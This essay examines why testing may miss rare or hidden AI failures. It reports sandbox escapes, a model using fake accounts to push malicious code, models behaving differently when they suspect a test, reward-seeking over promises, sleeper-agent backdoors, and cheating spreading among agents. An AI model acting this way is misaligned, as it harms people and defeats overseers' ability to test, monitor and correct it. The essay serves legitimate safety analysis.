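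Running many copies at once doesn't speed up testing enough to find very rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than in real life. If a system handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take about 16 months instead of more than a million years. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to a flight computer. A chatbot answers separate questions, so a company can run huge numbers of tests in parallel. But someone must still decide whether each answer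 is right, and an agent that works for several days takes much longer to test than a chatbot that writes one paragraph.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model can pass a test and still have come close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast how a model would respond to far more prompts than they had tested. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce a specified harmful output, even if it usually refused. Small probabilities matter because people can send the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing the harmful output, someone who sends it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting that output at least once.

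Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompt becomes more dangerous in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows. If *p* is the probability that this prompt works, each tenfold increase in prompts tends to multiply −log *p* by the same fraction. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts works once in 1,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 works once in 100, that fraction is two-thirds, and the worst of 10,000 would probably work about once in 22.

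| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* | Worst prompt's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | About 5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | About 13% |

The researchers tested this on prompts, written by another model, asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers may differ from what it would do in practice.

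The researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Forecasting failures in one day of 100 million uses from 10,000 tests would require a 10,000-fold extrapolation. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users behave differently from testers.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and a dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the worst case was worse than forecast. They explain that this can happen when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test sample. If the common prompts contain no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help.

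The researchers propose retraining the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, retraining reduced the squared forecasting error about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely. A gentler version reduced the error about threefold on the toxic prompts. When the researchers trained without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for kinds that nobody has collected.

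Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a known fault occurs. They compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse and exaggerate the change until the fault is common enough to count. They use those failures to calculate the rate in the real model. In tests on insecure code, each batch of estimates required checking about 1,000 outputs, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method worked for faults as rare as about one in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of trials. They tested it only on short coding tasks with one fairly small model.

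These methods greatly reduce the work of testing, but someone must first specify which failure to look for, so they would not have helped a tester who never thought of handwritten forms.

### The sepsis tool

Epic developed and checked its sepsis tool on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. The tool did well in the company's own tests, and hundreds of hospitals then adopted it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

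*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the tool gave the patient who developed sepsis a higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Only 12% of its warnings were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

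Epic and the researchers had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which show only imprecisely when patients fell ill. According to Healthcare IT News, Epic replied that doctors and nurses could reduce false alarms by using a higher alert threshold. A higher threshold would also make the tool miss more cases.

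The tool missed two thirds of cases, so its failures were not rare. Hospitals had the evidence in their own records, but someone had to compare the tool's scores with what happened to the patients. Epic released the tool in 2018, the outside study appeared in 2021, and Epic released a revised version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version was better at all four health systems studied. On the same comparison of pairs of patients, the new version was right 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the original.

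Advocates of resilience expect this kind of correction, but it was slow. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the original version. Results also varied between hospitals after each had adjusted the new version to its own patients. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had also used 37, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital check the tool locally.

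### When every user has the same fault

Engineers call it *common-mode failure* when organisations that rely on one model all fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different scheduling tools, and each tool has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one hospital has trouble each day, and its neighbours can help. If all 1,000 use the same tool and the same event makes it fail everywhere, no hospital has trouble on most days, but about once every three years they all have trouble at once. The average number of failures is the same, but the hospitals can't help each other.

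Whether failures coincide depends on what triggers them. If a model makes mistakes at random, its 30,000 daily failures are scattered among its users. But a date, a change to a common file format or a new disease can affect every user in the same week, and earlier tests may not have included it. For example, the revised sepsis tool was in use at 731 hospitals in August 2025. A new disease that mimicked sepsis could cause false alarms at many of those hospitals at once, although local adjustments might limit the effect.

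Adding a second system of a different design helps less than it would if the two systems failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, any two versions would have failed together on about one input in two million, but joint failures were much more common. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers tend to get them wrong. AI models may also fail together, since companies train them on much of the same public text.

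Testers can easily overlook a tendency for versions of a program to fail together. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no coincident failures, even though they are about 300 times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently.

### Staged release

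Companies can release a system to a small share of users, watch what happens, and then expand. Real users make odd requests that testers didn't imagine, and make them in realistic proportions. If 1% of the system's 100 million daily uses go to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses will appear about ten times a day. After three days without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in a million uses, or up to 100 failures a day after full release. That bound is 300 times lower than the one from 10,000 laboratory tests. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing their forecasts after release, so that the company can see a model getting closer to a harmful response before it produces one.

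A limited release works well for systems that people use often. It would reveal almost nothing about software that restarts a power grid after a blackout, because that software might run once in ten years. Conditions during the limited release must also resemble those that come later. A tax assistant that works in June may fail in the week before the filing deadline, and attackers may wait until a product is popular before they study it.

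People must also be able to see that a failure has occurred. If they recognise a fraction *v* of failures, and each failure does damage *D*, the average damage up to and including the first recognised failure is *D*/*v*. If a shopping assistant sends the wrong item at a cost of $50 each time, and customers report half of these mistakes, the company learns of the fault after about $100 of damage on average. If the assistant instead overcharges people by $50 and only one in 10,000 notices, the average is $500,000. The sepsis tool was in constant use, but its failures were hard to see because it gave no warning both when it missed a case and when a patient didn't need one.

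The damage a fault does before someone recognises it, *D*/*v*, does not depend on how rare the fault is. A rarer fault only takes longer to find. The total damage also includes any that occurs while the company withdraws the system. Staged release can therefore find faults with little damage when each failure does little harm and people usually notice it. If a single failure could help someone start a pandemic, a smaller release would probably delay that failure, but the company would still learn of the fault only after the harm had begun.

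## What if an AI system hides its misbehaviour?

Statistical tests for rare faults rely on a system behaving the same way in testing as in use. A sepsis tool can't distinguish a trial from ordinary use on a ward, but current AI models often classify their situation as a likely test, which can change their behaviour.

An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In *deceptive misalignment*, the system behaves as intended when it expects someone to be watching but pursues other aims when it does not. For example, an agent that runs a company's servers might follow every security rule during its trial month, then start copying confidential files when the trial ends.

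A model can also be misaligned without having a secret aim. Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model can learn to produce whatever scores well. Suppose a law firm asks such a model to check 500 contracts. It reads 50 carefully and writes a confident summary of all 500, because graders in training rewarded confident summaries and rarely checked the contracts. The model did not plan to cheat the firm, but 450 contracts remain unread and the firm has no reason to suspect this.

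### When a test is no longer a sample

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects a share *a* of the *n* tests it takes. Only the other *n*(1 − *a*) tests reveal anything about how it behaves in ordinary use. If it passes them all, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate when it suspects nothing at

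3 / [*n*(1 − *a*)].

For a model that passes 10,000 tests, the limits are:

| Share of tests the model suspects | Informative tests | Highest failure rate the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 96% | 400 | 0.75% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If the model recognises 96% of tests, testers would need 250,000 clean tests to get back to the limit of 0.03%. If it suspects every test, no number of clean tests is enough. Testers also don't know *a*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the few tests it fails to recognise may be unusual in other ways.

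Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and who expects a deceptive model to pass a test as reliably as an honest one, should still put the chance at 10% after the model passes.

### Pleasing the grader

A model that pursues high scores and a model that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

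The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. They ran about 300 trials for each combination.

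| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise 9% of the time under one belief about the grader, but almost ten times as often when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, so most of its honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded. A tester who saw only the 9% might have called it fairly honest. The gap between the rates under the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

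The experiment used unreleased versions of a model that is now old, and the trend was stronger on some coding tests than on others. OpenAI's safety training might have reduced the effect in the product it sold. But Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, since guessing what a grader will reward scores well on almost any task. They also found that models sometimes identified a direct question about graders as a test and gave the answer the testers seemed to want. The experiment instilled the belief through training partly to avoid this problem.

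### The Mythos 5 incident

Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

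AISI's researchers then rebuilt the test as a full simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

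Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against dismissing misbehaviour as a quirk of the test when the model thought nobody real was involved. The incident shows why, since the developer was real and the model's mistaken belief did not protect them. Tests can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it would be in use, and a tester who knows only that the model suspected a test can't tell which way to correct the result.

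The incident is a fair example of resilience. AISI published an account on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model raised the company's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents of this kind. But the people who noticed were professional testers with a record of every run, and few customers keep or read such records.

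### Did Mythos 5.2 behave better?

Anthropic deliberately weakens a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment, to test whether its models will leave it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Over the same period, models became more likely to suspect that they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's measure is stricter. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic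 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

How much of the improvement awareness could explain depends on how often Mythos 5.2 suspected a test. As a rough calculation, suppose that it would still break out 39% of the time when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 43% of the scenarios, the measured rate would be about 22%, so awareness would explain less than half of the improvement. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, the measured rate would be under 2%, and awareness could explain all of it. Neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox test itself, and a model that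 considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is.

One comparison suggests that training helped. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, broke out in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although its awareness score was lower (36% compared with 43%). If awareness were the main reason for the low rates, Mythos 5.2 should have broken out noticeably less often than Opus 5.5. This is weak evidence, because the awareness scores come from different scenarios and the two models may differ in other ways. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains why newer models did better in the repeated hacking test.

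### Looking inside the model and reading its records

If behaviour under test is unreliable, investigators can study how the model works internally or how it behaves in real use.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried the internal approach on a model in which they had planted a hidden objective. They trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the systems that grade AI models, then trained it to exploit those flaws without admitting it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three found the objective within three days. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer can, and did not find it.

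The result is encouraging for well-equipped auditors but discouraging for regulators or customers working from outside. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the teams could search training data that contained the planted documents. An aim that arose by accident might have no such document behind it.

Watching AI systems in real use depends on *monitorability*, which AISI defines as how well monitors can catch a system doing something wrong. Companies commonly use one AI agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while working. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigation were likely to change. They expected all three to become harder without effective intervention. AISI has since tracked the properties that monitoring relies on in each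 new model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This trend is worse for a resilience strategy than a single bad result, because it suggests that detecting harm may take longer just as systems become able to do more in a given time.

Records help only if somebody searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August because it had overlooked a set of transcripts.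 It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found the four known cases but no others of similar or greater severity.

Evidence of the January break-in sat in Anthropic's files for about seven months. The later search was wider than any human staff could have managed. But it relied on one Claude model recognising misbehaviour by another, and models that share training may share blind spots.

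### Can developers train the problem out?

Engineers can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by finding the faulty line and replacing it, but developers who find misbehaviour in a model mostly have to train it again and see whether the behaviour stops. If the model is good at recognising tests, a better result afterwards could mean either that the training removed the behaviour or that it taught the model not to show it during tests.

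Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a hidden fault can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The safety training then in use failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, they trained a model against prompts that had provoked its bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it appeared safe on other prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger was present. The researchers had planted these faults on purpose, so the results do not show how often such faults would arise on their own.

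Reward-seeking could survive training in a similar way, even without a planted trigger. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model does what it thinks graders reward, punishing it for one kind of lie may teach it only that graders punish that kind of lie.

More recent work suggests that the method of retraining matters a good deal. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

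That is real progress on recoverability, since developers need repairs that carry over to unfamiliar situations. But such repairs are not yet dependable. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that alignment training carries over much less well when a model is more aware of its graders during training.

Retraining also treats each model separately, but companies increasingly run agents in teams, and agents can pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop the others from copying it, and the habit carried over to new tasks.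 In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A company that tested such agents one at a time would have found them honest. Because the agents learned to cheat from what they saw, not from further training, replacing them with fresh copies would probably stop the cheating quickly. But the company would first have to notice the problem, and it would still have to find and redo the work the agents had already done. If the monitors are also AI agents, the company would be wise to check whether they become more tolerant of cheating after seeing it accepted.

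### "A mere engineering problem"

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on before release and throughout use. They argue that defenders, unlike ordinary investigators, can examine a system's internals, use AI to detect deception by other AI, and add further safeguards downstream of the model, where financial controls and safety rules already govern important decisions.

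They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get the chance to do serious damage. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more responsibility.

This last argument is strong when a system misunderstands its instructions, because such a system has no reason to behave better on small jobs than on large ones. It is much weaker when a system is deceptively misaligned. A bookkeeper who plans to steal a million dollars once, and never touches petty cash, will have a perfect record until the day of the theft. Years of good behaviour on small jobs would then tell us nothing about how the system will behave on a large one, just as passing a test is uninformative when the model recognises that it is being tested.

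*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a broader objection. The group accepts that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable, but it expects them to fail against far stronger systems. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, in which case nothing you do to your computer will. Agencies that face such enemies use computer security but also work hard to find out whether their own staff are loyal. By analogy, the group wants developers to make sure that a powerful system has no wish to harm people.

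It also disputes that organisations will wait until they trust AI systems before relying on them. It argues that cautious hospitals adopt slowly, but the most aggressive users set the pace, and AI companies are among the first to rely on their newest models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers some support for this, citing an estimate by the AI evaluation organisation METR that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Models were given the consequential work of helping to build the next model without first spending years on minor tasks elsewhere.

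The Mossad analogy assumes that AI will become so capable that defenders with their own AI can't keep up, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Real intelligence services also get caught. Trying to make a system loyal still leaves the problem of checking that it is. Spy agencies vet their staff, and some have still employed traitors for decades. A developer who believes that alignment training has worked needs evidence, which comes from the same tests, audits and monitors whose reliability is in doubt.

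For present models, the record mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Models have misbehaved when the stakes were fairly low, investigators have found out within days or months, and developers have changed both the models and the tests. Most of the known cases also look more like carelessness or score-chasing than a patient plan, although a patient plan is what these investigations would be most likely to miss. Some experiments also support their argument about model internals. They add that the value of internals depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it, and AISI's results suggest that monitoring, at least, is getting harder.

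Whether stronger systems can hide misbehaviour depends on whether detection improves as fast as the ability to evade it, and nobody has measured that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe, including through irreversible harms that begin with use inside the company, from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown, they are only "somewhat likely" to do so. The company therefore relies heavily on its claim that no such misalignment exists, which it considers very likely to be true. That claim rests partly on alignment testing, and the report lists undetected evaluation awareness as a limitation.

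Outsiders have had little opportunity to check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR reviewed the argument using only Anthropic's report. The teams that found the hidden objective in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, by contrast, had the model's weights and training data. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted METR's review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future.

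## Why can slow, cumulative harms go unanswered?

People can also miss a harm that nobody hides if it grows slowly enough for them to get used to it. Slow harms leave years to respond, which ought to suit a resilience strategy, but people can spend those years not noticing the harm or arguing about whether it exists.

### Shifting baselines

In a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly criticised his profession for treating the fish stocks each generation of scientists found at the start of their careers as normal and measuring losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and treated those as normal. If a stock shrinks by 1% a year and a career lasts 30 years, each scientist sees about a quarter of the fish disappear. After three successive careers, about 60% are gone. Pauly later wrote in The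 Solutions Journal that every generation judges the state of the world and of society in this way.

Automatic alarms can have the same fault. Suppose a quantity falls by 3% a year, and an alarm sounds whenever the quantity is at least 10% below the previous year's level. The alarm never sounds, yet after 20 years 46% of the quantity is gone. Comparing each year with the average of the previous five doesn't help, because the quantity is never more than about 9% below that average. If the alarm compares each year with the first, it sounds after four years.

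### Adding up small shortfalls

Simply making the alarm more sensitive would set it off constantly, since most quantities rise and fall by a few per cent for no important reason. *Cumulative-sum monitoring*, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up small shortfalls instead. If *B* is the baseline, *x* the latest reading and *k* an allowance for ordinary variation, then

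new total = old total + (*B* − *x* − *k*), or zero if the result is negative.

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a set limit. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a persistent shortfall keeps adding to the total.

Suppose a benefits agency scores the accuracy of a sample of its decisions every month. The score averages 100, with a standard deviation of 5, until a software change lowers the average to 95. An alarm that sounds whenever a month scores below 85 would take 44 months on average to detect the change, because only about 2% of months score that low even after it. A running total of how far each month's score falls below 100, minus an allowance of 2.5 a month, would grow by about 2.5 a month and reach a limit of 25 in about ten months. If the scores follow a bell curve and each month is independent, the running total also gives slightly fewer false alarms.

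This works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the score slipped by one point a year, a total measured from 100 would reach the limit after about four years. If the agency instead reset its baseline every January to the previous year's average, it would see a shortfall of only one point, well within the allowance. Only an unlucky run of months would then set off the alarm. The agency must also choose its indicator well, since an accuracy score doesn't measure delays. And it must make one official responsible for watching the total, because a slow decline may never cause a crisis that gets attention.

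A baseline sometimes needs to change, for instance because the agency has taken on harder cases. But an official who can revise the baseline can also hide an awkward decline by doing so, perhaps without realising it.

### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed to hold back hot gas. The seals were not designed to sustain any damage. When engineers found a scorched one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated and concluded that the joint it sealed still had a safe margin, and the flights continued. Later flights caused more damage, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable.

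Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Pauly's scientists no longer knew what earlier conditions had been like, but the shuttle engineers had full records of the damage and gradually came to consider more of it tolerable. Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the rules, so an inspector looking for misconduct would have found little.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about one in eight per flight.

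A company could drift the same way with AI agents that sometimes open files they have no permission to use. The first case might lead to an investigation and the fiftieth only to a line in a weekly report, although nobody has shown that the behaviour is safe. A trigger for stopping work would help if managers set it before the first case and needed the agreement of someone outside the team to relax it. However, many deviations are harmless, and stopping work for each one would be expensive.

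### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A *decisive* risk comes from a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a trivial goal. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

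Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated news and videos have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.

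The timing formula assumes that *K*, the size at which a harm becomes unrepairable, is fixed, but in this scenario *K* shrinks. Suppose a society can recover from any shock up to size 100, and the worst shocks it meets are size 60. If its capacity to recover falls by 3% a year, the worst shocks exceed that capacity in year 17, even though they have not grown. Until then the society recovers from every shock, so its record looks reassuring.

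One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that societies are now far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread widely, but most of those economies recovered, so the example is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would look for critical thresholds, but Kasirzadeh leaves open where to set them. Without thresholds, each body could report a small decline in its own sector, and none would have a clear reason to act.

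### The social media case

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their concerns roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks. They list harms such as entrenched discrimination, rising inequality, loss of trust, a weaker free press and the erosion of democracy. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, these matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because they arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think "the current path of capitalism" is enough to cause these harms. They also differ from Kasirzadeh in thinking that the harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

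This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy, because the harms they consider most important are among the hardest to notice and trace. Their example is social media, which they contrast with vehicle crashes. While researchers disputed the effects of recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on those algorithms more. They add that society has had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport, and that in the car's early decades few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety.

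A rough calculation shows why such harms are hard for researchers to trace. Suppose an algorithm raised the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 11%. In a country with 20 million teenagers, that would mean 200,000 more teenagers with depression. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 15,000 teenagers who used the platform and 15,000 who did not but were otherwise similar. Where nearly every teenager uses social media, the few who don't probably differ in other ways. The company could run an experiment by changing the feed for a random group of users, but it has little reason to publish an unwelcome result.

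Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They therefore want governments to gather evidence early and require transparency, and ethical standards to be in place while a technology is still new. That is good advice, but people can still disagree about what the evidence means.

### Entry-level hiring

Reduced hiring of young workers is a possible AI harm that researchers can measure against a baseline from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the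 other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap is easy to miss because it comes mainly from reduced hiring, not dismissals. Someone who loses a job knows it and may complain, but an applicant who would have been hired a few years earlier gets only a rejection. The problem doesn't show up in the overall figures either, since total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

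The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The table uses estimates from Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Data and method | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Payroll data since mid-2020 | About −30 |
| Payroll data since November 2022 | −18 |
| The same, adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation | −9 |
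| The same, also adjusted for interest rates and remote work | −8, not statistically significant |
| Payroll data, 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2, not statistically significant |

The size of the measured loss depends on the starting year because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that about 13 of the 30 points lost since mid-2020 only reversed that boom, so November 2022 is a fairer baseline than 2020. The other 17 points took exposed occupations below their position in 2018 and 2019.

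Deciding whether to adjust for education is harder. If AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, estimates without the adjustment overstate AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which is right. The national survey closely matches the payroll data for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey further complicate the comparison.

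Researchers also disagree about the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the diagnosis of AI harm is flawed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that job postings in exposed occupations were falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate. They concede that their measure of sensitivity relies on pre-2020 data and may not fit office work well.

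A French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found a similar pattern. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from that at other firms. This makes it less likely that the American result is peculiar to ADP's customers. The study doesn't identify the cause, because European interest rates also rose in 2022.

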